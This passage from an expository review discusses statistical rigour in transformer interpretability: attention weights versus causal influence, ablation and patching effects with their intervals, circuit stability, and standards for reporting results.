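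The shift in attention was also checked only at a distance of 5, but the most important null results are for distances from 40 to 90. At those distances, the attention sink could have absorbed the added attention. If it did, the experiment didn't test the relay idea there.

A more basic limitation is that the experiment tested only whether extra attention improves predictions. Attention could strongly influence the output even if adding more doesn't improve it, because training may already have found a good allocation. Gains at some distances and losses at others are what we would expect if the bias changed the predictions without improving them overall. To test influence, researchers would need to measure how much the predictions changed, for better or worse.

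The same study contains evidence that function words matter in some models. In OPT-1.3B, replacing the prepositions in the 50 tokens before a target word lowered its probability by 0.094, compared with 0.063 for replacing the same number of content words. In GPT-2, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries lowered the target word's probability less than inserting random words did (0.007 compared with 0.029 at distance 80). Dangal and Shakya infer that function words contribute through the information stored in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. The comma result is weak evidence for this, because the random words also went into random positions.

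In a final test, the models read four facts about invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. The results for the two larger models in this test, with 200 trials at each distance, were:

| Distance to the fact | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| 50 tokens | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| 80 tokens | 58.5% | 84.0% |

By 80 tokens, mean attention had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B and 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and OPT-1.3B retrieved distant facts more often. This is what one would expect from the models' attention, though Dangal and Shakya say it is the opposite. Within each model, however, accuracy rose as mean attention fell, which is difficult to explain if mean attention limits retrieval. The spacing between the facts also grew with distance, so the rise in accuracy may be due to the layout. Comparing two models that differ in many other ways can't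 settle whether mean attention limits retrieval.

To save memory, some software discards the stored vectors of tokens that have received little attention, on the assumption that those tokens matter least. If attention is a poor guide to influence, this could remove information the model still needs.

### Induction heads

For some individual heads, interventions support the interpretation suggested by the attention pattern. The best-known example is the induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head attends to "Lovelace", the token that followed the first "Ada", and raises the probability that the model writes "Lovelace" again.

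The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At "Lovelace", that earlier head records that the preceding token was "Ada". The induction head's query at the second "Ada" can then match the key at "Lovelace". In this explanation, both attention patterns have a definite role, and the value and output matrices must also carry the right information.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) removed induction heads and measured how much better the model predicted tokens late in a text than tokens near its beginning. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced this advantage. For larger models, the evidence was mostly correlational. For example, induction heads form at about the same point in training as the advantage appears.

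A precise estimate of a head's mean attention on repeated text shows only that the head attends to the expected token. Removing the head shows whether the model's predictions depend on it. The two results together are much more convincing than either alone, because a head could affect predictions for reasons unrelated to its most obvious attention pattern.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, make the strongest case that attention weights contain usable information about influence. They define influence by removal: a part of the prompt is influential if the model becomes less likely to produce the same response without it. Their method, AT2, gives each part s of the prompt the score

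$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, \bar{a}_{lh}(s)$$

Here ā is the total attention that head h of layer l gives to the tokens in s, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θ is a learned coefficient for that head. If all the coefficients are equal, the scores rank the parts as plain mean attention would. AT2 starts from equal coefficients and adjusts them.

Suppose head A gives a relevant sentence 0.60 of its attention and an irrelevant one 0.05, while head B gives the relevant sentence 0.05 and the irrelevant one 0.80. The plain means are 0.325 for the relevant sentence and 0.425 for the irrelevant one, so the irrelevant sentence ranks first. Multiplying head A's weights by a coefficient of 1 and head B's by 0.1, then summing, gives scores of 0.605 and 0.13, so the relevant sentence ranks first.

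The coefficients come from experiments on the model itself:

1. Take 2,000 training examples and remove a random half or so of the tokens in question from each, 32 times over.
2. After each removal, measure the probability that the model assigns to its original response.
3. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with these probabilities on the logit scale.

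This requires about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. For a new prompt, AT2 needs only the attention weights.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, with 400 new examples from each dataset. They removed parts at random and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. They also removed the five highest-scoring parts and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell.

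On both measures, AT2 consistently beat plain mean attention and a gradient-based method. It did about as well as fitting a separate predictor for every prompt, which takes at least 32 extra model runs each time. AT2's coefficients worked almost as well when they came from a general dataset as when they came from the task itself.

Plain mean attention was quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini. On one question about an American football match, one of the model's heads attended to the three field-goal distances that appear in the answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated text. The largest coefficients for this model were concentrated in the middle layers, whereas in the other two models they were spread more evenly. This concentration may partly explain why averaging over all heads works so poorly for Phi-3.5-mini.

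In a further test, the researchers used the scores to shorten the prompt. The model had to answer questions from several passages, only two of which were relevant. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the answers more than selecting passages by plain mean attention did.

These results are compatible with those of Dangal and Shakya, who averaged attention over all heads and applied the same bias to all of them. Averaging can hide a signal that is present in only a few heads, and a uniform bias can disturb useful heads along with irrelevant ones. Dangal and Shakya also tested whether changing attention improves performance, whereas the results above concern whether existing attention predicts the effect of removing text.

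A head's attention can predict which tokens influence the output without causing that influence. For example, a head can have a large coefficient in AT2 because it attends to the same tokens as the heads that carry the information. AT2 would then rank the tokens correctly even if ablating that head had no effect. Rank correlation also measures only the order of the predicted effects, not their size. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add that a weighted sum of attention can't represent interactions, such as two sentences that each make the other unnecessary. They also note that attention contributes to the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including those the model doesn't choose.

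The evidence from both studies comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the coefficients must be learned separately for each model. A researcher who reports that head 5.1 gives 0.30 ± 0.01 of its attention to the previous token therefore can't assume that this attention predicts influence just because attention did in another model. To test this directly, the researcher could ablate the head on each of the same 400 prompts, record the change in the output, and check whether the change is larger where the head's attention is higher. The measured effects would also have sampling error.

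## Intervention effects and their own uncertainty

Like mean attention, the effect of ablating or patching a head is an average over a sample of prompts, so it needs a defined estimand, an interval and a baseline.

### Measuring an effect on each prompt

The researcher begins by choosing an output measure, such as the log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The effect of ablating a head on prompt p is then

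$$\Delta_p = m_p(\text{intact model}) - m_p(\text{head ablated})$$

where m is the output measure. Each prompt runs through both versions of the model, so the effects are paired differences, and the t-interval and the bootstrap apply to them directly.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) measured this effect for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task. Each prompt contains four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the correct continuation is the fourth word. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and measured them again on another 100. On average, ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). Since e^−0.412 is 0.66, a typical ablation cut the word's probability by about a third.

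Accuracy would have been a poor output measure here. The intact model already copied correctly 99.5% of the time, and an ablation could greatly lower the probability of the correct answer without changing the model's answers. On a second task, simple addition, GPT-2 small got every answer wrong, so the bootstrap interval for its accuracy ran from 0% to 0% and no ablation could have lowered that accuracy. Log-probability can still change in both cases.

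An interval also can't reveal a mistake in the intervention itself. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of the attention block's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads, so it removed a bit of every head instead of all of one. The resulting effects were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads, yet a bootstrap interval around the faulty effects would have looked normal.

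In activation patching, researchers often rescale the effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) uses

$$E = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

where p is the confidence of a simple classifier that reads the model's last layer. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it moved the output all the way to the value for the source prompt. The study's intervals come from a bootstrap that redraws whole prompt pairs. If the two unpatched values are close together, the ratio becomes unstable. With 0.50 for the target, 0.52 for the source and 0.56 after patching, E is 3, and a few such pairs can dominate the mean.

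### Comparing with random heads

Removing any head disturbs the model a little, so an effect above zero is weak evidence that a particular head is special. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their mean effect was 0.029, and 90% of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113. Sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five had a mean effect of 0.051. None of the random sets reached 0.412, the effect of the chosen five, which gives a p-value of 1/1,001. The range for the random sets describes how much the effect varies between sets of heads on the same prompts, so it is not a confidence interval. The confidence interval for the chosen five, 0.353 to 0.474, reflects uncertainty from the sample of prompts.

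Huang chose the five heads for their large effects, and the heads ranked almost the same in both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so the chosen heads were bound to have larger effects than random sets. A random control is more informative when researchers choose the heads by some other criterion, such as mean attention or results on a different task. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only their repeated-symbol prompts, then ablated them while the model judged which of two claims more reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads selected using the reports themselves. They give no intervals for these drops.

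Comparing a single head with the others in its layer has limited statistical power. Even if head 5.1 has the largest effect of the twelve heads in its layer, its p-value can be no lower than 1/12, or 0.083.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls for patching. One patches the circuit's heads with values from a prompt that has the same rule but different tokens, and the other patches random heads outside the circuit. The paper attributes an effect to the circuit only if the effect is larger than in both controls.

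Heads that have a larger effect than random heads may still be useful for everything the model does. Huang subtracted the five heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 (p = 0.078 when compared with random sets of heads), and it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274) in a larger run with 500 prompts. Huang therefore doesn't claim that the heads are specific to copying.

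Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, from attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the other main part of each transformer layer. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the same number of random parts of the same type. But removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than removing the circuits of other tasks with one extraction method, and 5.4 points more with the other. Feed-forward blocks made up a large part of these circuits, so the result is weaker evidence about attention heads alone.

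### Attention and effect side by side

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports both attention and ablation effects for the same heads. A 51-million-parameter model read a secret code word and had to repeat it later in the text. Xu identified four heads in layer 0 by tracking how varied each head's output became during training, without looking at attention or ablation results. The table shows their mean attention to the code word from the position where the model has to repeat it, over 200 examples, and the accuracy after ablation. The intact model's accuracy was 0.843.

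| Ablated | Mean attention to the code word | Accuracy | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | 0.146 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.139 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.228 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.268 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four | 0.195 | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four control heads | 0.040 | 0.847 | −0.004 |

The heads that attend to the code word are clearly the ones that matter as a group, but attention poorly predicts the size of each head's effect. Head 15 has only 18% more attention than head 14 but more than three times the effect. Intervening on all four heads together has almost twice the sum of their separate effects, so the heads partly compensate for one another.

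Xu gives no intervals, which matters for head 3. If the two accuracies are treated as independent, the 2,000 test examples give a fall in accuracy of 0.012 ± 0.023, an interval that includes zero. Comparing the answers example by example could narrow the interval to as little as ±0.005, but calculating its actual width would require the individual results.

Other studies also find that a head's attention does not always predict the effect of ablating it. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer for tabular data. Two heads in its first layer had equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when ablated. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) selects the ten heads with the highest routing scores for each of nine tasks. Of these 90 selections, 31 in one version of the model and 46 in another were among the 100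 heads with the largest effects under mean ablation. Picking at random from the model's 1,024 heads would give about nine.

A head can also matter for reasons other than where it attends. Li and colleagues took some of their selected heads and separately patched where each head attends and what it writes. On their scale, 1 means a patch fully reproduces the difference between two kinds of prompt, and 0 means it does no better than leaving the head alone. In three of the four symbol orderings, patching what the head writes scored 0.85 to 0.92, while patching where it attends scored 0.12 to 0.35. In the fourth, patching where it attends scored slightly higher (0.72 against 0.61). Mean attention would therefore describe the less important part of what most of these heads do.

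A report on head 5.1 could therefore put the two kinds of result together. The attention figures below come from the earlier example with 400 prompts, and the others are invented:

| Quantity, over the same 400 prompts | Mean | 95% interval | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the previous token | 0.30 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Fall in log-probability, head 5.1 ablated | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.40 |
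| Same, average of the other 11 heads in layer 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.10 |

The mean ablation effect is clearly above zero and above that of a typical neighbouring head, but the effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt. If the effect is normally distributed, ablating the head makes the correct token less likely on about 62% of prompts and more likely on the rest.

The researcher can also report the correlation between attention and effect across prompts. If it is 0.10, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.20, the head's effect is hardly larger on prompts where the head attends more to the previous token. That would be a reason to doubt that this attention explains the effect, although the correlation can also be low because the value vectors differ between prompts.

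### How stable causal scores are

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much intervention results vary. They worked with edges, the connections between parts of a model. The causal score of an edge e is

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here x is a prompt, x_corr is an altered version of it, M_e is the value that the edge carries, and Y is the output measure. The score is the change in Y when the model runs on x but the edge carries its value from x_corr. Each pair of prompts has its own score, so the usual estimand is the mean score over a population of pairs.

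In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact score on two tasks often had a standard deviation across prompt pairs of about half its mean. Exact scores require separate runs of the model for every edge, so most researchers use an approximation called edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the edge's value by the gradient of the output measure. With this method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

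With a standard deviation of half the mean, 100 independent pairs give a standard error of 5% of the mean, which is small enough for estimating one edge's score. The same variation is a problem when a procedure has to select a few edges from the roughly 32,500 in GPT-2 small. If two edges have true scores of 1.00 and 0.98, each with an independent standard error of 0.05, the sample puts them in the wrong order 39% of the time.

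Méloux and colleagues then measured how much this affects whole circuits. They drew 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, extracted a circuit from each with a refined version of the approximation, and compared the circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. The average was 0.56. Two circuits of 20 edges with this overlap share about 14. The averages for each model and task were:

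| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Predicting a later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Matching verb to subject | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

In the name task, the circuits from Llama-3.2-1B also disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce a model's behaviour. Datasets newly drawn from the same kind of source gave a higher average overlap of 0.79. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. Surprisingly, though, new data changed the circuits less than resampling did, and differences in the size or variety of the datasets might be part of the reason.

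The circuit found also depended on the method of analysis. In one Llama model, changing how the procedure combined scores and which replacement values it used produced a circuit whose overlap with the reference circuit was only 0.09. Li and Subramani's two extraction methods gave circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between circuits that one method found for different tasks. A bootstrap that keeps the method fixed does not include any of this variation.

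Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only GPT-2 small on the verb task meets this threshold. The threshold is stricter for small circuits, because two eight-edge circuits that share seven edges overlap by only 7/9, or 0.78. Some circuits in the name task had as few as three edges. The overlap score also counts every edge equally, so a circuit whose most important edges are stable can still score poorly if its minor edges change.

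### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests for a circuit that researchers have already found. Three of them check strict ideals:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random input.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the original model's performance.
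- **Minimality.** No edge of the circuit should be unnecessary. To judge this, the test compares the effect of removing an edge with the effect of removing one from a randomly added path.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into small models and to four that researchers had discovered in trained ones. Both built-in circuits passed all three tests. Among the discovered circuits, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the circuit for completing Python documentation passed minimality. The two in GPT-2 small, for choosing names and predicting years, failed all three. Removing about half the edges of the year circuit did not make it a worse match for the model.

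The discovered circuits did much better on two more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. For example, the name and year circuits matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

Passing a strict test is weak evidence when the sample is small, because a circuit passes if the test fails to reject the hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, and a small sample makes rejection unlikely. Suppose a circuit outperforms the model on 6 of 20 prompts. The equivalence test allows a true share between 40% and 60%. If the true share were 40%, a result of 6 or fewer would occur 25% of the time, so the circuit passes. With 60 of 200 prompts, the share is still 30%, but the circuit clearly fails. The confidence interval for the share shows the difference, running from about 15% to 52% in the small sample and from about 24% to 37% in the large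 one.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation. They add that the flexible tests depend on the size and choice of the random circuits, and that circuits are not robust to changes in the experimental set-up. The tests also take the circuit as given, so they don't account for the variation between resamples that Méloux and colleagues measured.

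### Why a precise effect can fit several mechanisms

Non-identifiability, described earlier, also affects interventions. Méloux and colleagues distinguish it from instability. When a circuit changes between resamples, several explanations may fit equally well, but the change could also come from small samples or rough approximations.

#### Backup pathways

In the name task, the model is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three heads in GPT-2 small write the correct name to the output. The model's preference for that name is the difference between its raw scores for the two names. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three heads changes this preference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Even an extremely narrow interval around 0.28 could therefore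 mislead readers into thinking that the three heads hardly matter.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can score the same as an irrelevant head on any measure that tests heads one at a time in the intact model. They therefore ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and look for effects that grow. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

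*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains the same kind of compensation differently. It proposes that some parts of the model always oppose the main one, in proportion to its signal, so removing the main part also removes the opposition, and nothing switches on. A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that the rest of the model partly makes up for the loss.

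Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal in small steps. The response should bend at some level if a part switches on, and follow a straight line if the part responds in proportion to the signal. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 parts had a slope clearly different from zero, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at other strengths fairly well. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the pattern. The experiments in the larger models cover only one task, and they note that other smooth curves might also fit.

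#### Replacement values

Setting a head's output to zero (zero ablation) may give later layers inputs unlike those in training, so part of the measured effect may come from that unfamiliarity. Replacing the output with its average (mean ablation) reduces this problem but changes the estimand. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation between prompts, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose a head adds 2.3 to the correct answer's score on half the prompts and 1.7 on the other half, and later layers leave this unchanged. Zero ablation lowers the score by 2.0 on average. Mean ablation lowers it by 0.3 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.3 on the rest, so its average effect is zero.

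The same replacement can also be a mild change on one prompt and an extreme one on another. Ahmad and colleagues measure this on a scale where +1 is a part's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. If a neuron's values on the two prompts are 5 and 3, setting it to zero puts it at −4 on this scale, far outside the natural range. If they are 5 and 1, setting it to zero puts it at −1.5. An average over many prompts therefore mixes the effects of mild and extreme changes.

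#### The choice of counterfactual

In activation patching, the altered prompt determines what the experiment measures. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions and alters them in two ways, by swapping the correct option's symbol or by swapping its content. A head that tracks only the symbols could have a large effect under the first alteration and none under the second. Méloux and colleagues found that changing only the amount of random noise in the altered input changed which edges the procedure selected.

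### Stating the assumptions

A causal conclusion therefore depends on assumptions that estimating the effect and its interval doesn't test. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three for activation patching: the parts under study account for all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the output measure reflects the property of interest. They argue that papers should state such assumptions, as economists do when they claim a causal effect.

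Lin and Liu examined 10 well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to these assumptions, though 6 discussed them in part. A second audit, in which two people classified each of 30 papers, also found no such section. Depending on how disagreements were settled, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers presented a measure such as an ablation effect as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it.

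The 0 out of 30 result is weaker evidence than it looks. The two people worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely show whether the main text has such a section. The smaller audit did search the main texts, but only one person classified those papers. Lin and Liu also chose both samples deliberately instead of at random, so we can't conclude that fewer than about 10% of all papers have such a section, as 0 out of 30 would suggest for a random sample. The two people often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's κ was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

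Lin and Liu say their case rests on the logic of causal claims, not on how common the omission is. They ask authors to test at least one assumption or say what evidence would count against it. For head 5.1, a researcher could ablate the model's other previous-token heads and then remeasure the effect of ablating 5.1. If the effect grew from 0.12 to 0.50, the original interval of 0.08 to 0.16 would have been accurate for the intact model but would have left out most of the effect the head can have.

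## How interpretability studies report uncertainty, and what a good report contains

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) says that interpretability researchers have no widely accepted and consistently enforced standard for checking experiments. As an example, it describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of how small neural networks learn the operations of mathematical groups. A third study later showed that both explanations were partly correct but differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

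Lan and colleagues list four pitfalls that can affect any kind of interpretability study: explanations that fail on broader data, results shown only for favourable examples, no comparison with random models, and no interventions. A paper could avoid all four and still report an interval calculated as if tokens were independent observations. The NeurIPS conference has more detailed rules on error bars.

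### The NeurIPS checklist

Every paper submitted to NeurIPS must include a completed checklist of 16 questions. One question is whether the paper reports error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support its main claims. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to state:

- which source of variation the error bars cover, such as the random starting point or the split between training and test data
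- how they calculated the error bars
- what they assumed, such as normally distributed errors
- whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error

Error bars of one standard error are acceptable if the paper labels them. NeurIPS prefers bars of two standard errors to a claimed 96% confidence interval if authors haven't verified that the errors are normally distributed. GPT-2's attention sink figure, 0.563 ± 0.004, takes this form.

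Authors have to answer the question, but they don't have to report error bars. They can answer "no" and give a reason, such as that the calculations would take too much compute, and this is generally not grounds for rejection. Limited compute is a good reason not to retrain a large model several times, but rarely a good reason to leave out an interval over prompts, because the researchers have already run the model on all of them.

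An interval can meet all four instructions and still be wrong. The earlier interval for 6,000 token positions was about three times too narrow, but it would meet them if the researcher reported using the standard error across positions, the usual formula, and an assumption of normally distributed errors. The checklist includes independence assumptions in a separate question about limitations, but researchers can follow its guidance on error bars without reporting the number of independent units.

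That guidance also doesn't cover which average the error bars describe, what baseline the mean should exceed, or how many heads the researchers searched. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), for computational linguistics papers, comes closer to covering the first point because it includes an item on clearly defining the statistics a paper reports.

In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) traces how the NeurIPS question grew from a single line in 2021 to detailed guidance in 2024, and doubts that the additions help. Recht objects that nobody has explained why these rules would improve papers, or whether they do. Recht also argues that a test with 15 questions needs no statistics, because readers can look at the answers, and that it makes little sense to demand details of normal approximations while leaving the release of code optional.

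The first objection is fair, since a rule can be sensible without measurably changing what people publish. The second holds when solving even one problem would be a notable result, but a claim about mean attention usually extends to prompts that nobody has run. The point about code is the most relevant to attention studies, because code shows exactly which weights went into a mean. If authors don't release it, they have to specify those weights in the paper.

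### What studies do in practice

In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 on interpretable machine learning in genomics. They used a language model to extract details from each paper. One of them checked the results for 100 randomly chosen papers and found 98% agreement. Of the papers surveyed, 86% used only one interpretability method, nearly half relied on visual inspection to judge the explanations, and fewer than 3% included laboratory experiments to test them. Most papers reported one to three successful examples, typically without disclosing whether the researchers had examined others or whether any had failed.

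The survey didn't record whether papers reported error bars, and practice in genomics may differ from practice in research on language models. But the researchers also ran an experiment that shows why a few examples are weak evidence. They applied five interpretability methods to models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA, using over 88,000 sequences with known binding sites. For two of the five proteins, successful examples were easy to find even though the regions the methods rated most important in one model hardly ever overlapped with the true sites.

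Zhou and colleagues recommend that papers report the mean, standard deviation and percentiles over all test cases, and state how the authors chose any example they show. This advice applies to papers that illustrate an attention head with its pattern on a single sentence.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that a mean can also be stable while the results behind it are not. The paper studied scores for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features. One language model describes each feature in words, and another scores how well the description predicts when the feature is active. The study varied the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions, then compared the resulting variation with the differences between autoencoder designs.

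In the smaller of two models, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in one of the four types of score, while the autoencoder design accounted for less than 7%. Mean scores were fairly stable under most conditions, but the ranking of features was not. For three of the four types of score, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as random selections would. With around 250 features, two random sets of ten share 0.4 features on average.

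The study's main comparison is somewhat one-sided because it adds up four sources of variation in the procedure and compares the total with one source of variation in the design. However, the 59% comes from a single source, so the conclusion doesn't depend on adding them up. The study also tests only whether the scores are consistent, not whether they measure how interpretable a feature is.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on several random draws and reporting how well the scores or the top features agree. An attention study can similarly rank heads on two separate samples of prompts and compare the top ten. Two random sets of ten out of 144 heads would share 0.7 heads on average, so an overlap of eight or nine would be strong evidence of a stable ranking. Mean attention is probably more stable than these scores because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgments.

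Labels on error bars are another weak point. Readers may mistake a bar of one standard error for a 95% interval, although its coverage is only about 68%. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* describes recent benchmark results from AI companies, where almost all the error bars showed standard errors. This is an informal observation about model evaluations, not a count.

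### The case for qualitative evidence

Some researchers doubt that more statistics would make interpretability more rigorous. In the Anthropic note *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that a young field doesn't yet know which quantities are worth measuring. They criticise papers that carefully measure a metric when the main weakness is whether it tracks the property it was defined to capture. In their own research, summary statistics made one training method look promising until they inspected individual features.

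"Reflections on Qualitative Research" suggests looking for the "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise or an artefact of the measurement. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope needed no error bars, and they would have been convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting objects first. But the structure must come from the thing under study. Some methods for showing which pixels matter to a neural network produce striking images mainly because they reproduce the structure of the original picture.

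Attention patterns can contain both structure specific to a head and structure imposed by the mask. Suppose a researcher gives a model a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once, and one head's table of attention weights has a sharp diagonal line because each token in the second copy attends to the token 49 places back. If the line moves to 79 places back when the repeated sequence has 80 tokens, noise is not a plausible explanation. A few such tables are enough to show that the head can behave like an induction head. The mask also gives the tables a triangular shape, as it does for every head in the model.

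These tables don't show how often the head behaves this way in ordinary text or how much of its attention is involved. Claims about either are claims about averages, which need a sample and usually an interval. Olah and Jermyn accept quantitative work where it is appropriate. They see qualitative results as a way to check that researchers are measuring the right thing, but warn that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative work too.

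Méloux and colleagues set a more demanding standard in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They want every interpretability claim to come with a measure of uncertainty, computational nulls, robustness checks and an analysis of whether other explanations would fit equally well. They also ask researchers to state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. They acknowledge that their framework does not apply in some settings.

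The researcher who used a classifier to match tokens to their responses recommends averaging related measurements until the averages are independent, then using a simple test. In a study of 20 chains of reasoning, the researcher's team had over 100,000 related data points, so they calculated one correlation for each chain. They reported the average correlation and that 18 of the 20 were positive. Readers can check this result themselves. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, 18 or more would be positive in only about one in 5,000 studies.

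These views suit different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. A striking pattern can establish that a behaviour exists, but a claim about its typical size needs statistics. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors, researchers can also submit a high-risk idea with preliminary results, or a negative result, as a separate type of contribution, and reviewers interpret the criteria accordingly.

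### Rewriting a results sentence

Biologists agreed in 2001 on the minimum information that a report on a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, should contain. Lan and colleagues cite this as a model for interpretability. They want guidelines to cover only what an experiment really needs, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. For mean attention, the minimum fits into a short paragraph. Take this weak sentence, in which all the numbers are invented:

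> Head 5.1 attends strongly to the previous token (0.30 ± 0.01, n = 12,000), which shows that it helps the model copy repeated phrases.

The sentence doesn't define the "±". The most obvious reading, that 0.01 is half the width of a 95% interval for 12,000 independent weights, can't be right because it would require the weights to have a standard deviation of 0.56. Weights between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.30 can't have a standard deviation above √(0.30 × 0.70), or 0.46. The 0.01 must come from a different calculation, and readers can't tell which one.

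A full version, again with invented numbers, could be:

> In 400 English Wikipedia articles, head 5.1 gave the previous token an average of 0.30 of its attention (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.31; standard deviation between articles 0.10). A head that spread its attention evenly would give that token 0.03.

A note in the caption or the methods section would supply the rest:

> The articles are a random sample of English Wikipedia articles with at least 50 tokens. The mean covers positions 21 to 50 and gives every article equal weight. The input includes the start token, and the mean uses the attention weights without rescaling. The interval is a t-interval on the 400 article means. In a separate random sample of 400 articles, head 5.1 had the highest mean of the model's 144 heads. These results describe one trained model and do not measure what the head contributes to its output.

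The first three sentences of the note define the estimand and the aggregation rule, so another researcher could use them to calculate the same average. If the authors tried other reasonable rules, such as leaving out the start token, they should also report how much the mean changed.

The 12,000 weights in the weak sentence come from one trained model, with 30 positions in each of 400 articles. Only the articles count as independent units.

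The standard deviation and the number of articles also let readers make calculations that the authors didn't think of. Suppose a second paper uses the same aggregation rule on a different model and reports a mean of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.12 over 100 articles. The two means have standard errors of 0.005 and 0.012, so their difference has a standard error of 0.013 and a 95% interval from about 0.004 to 0.056. If the second paper had included the first 20 positions, the same calculation would compare two different kinds of average.

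The paper should also contain a histogram of the 400 article means, with the overall mean and its interval marked on an axis that covers the full range of the data.

The note has to include the number of heads and the separate sample because the authors picked head 5.1 for its high mean.

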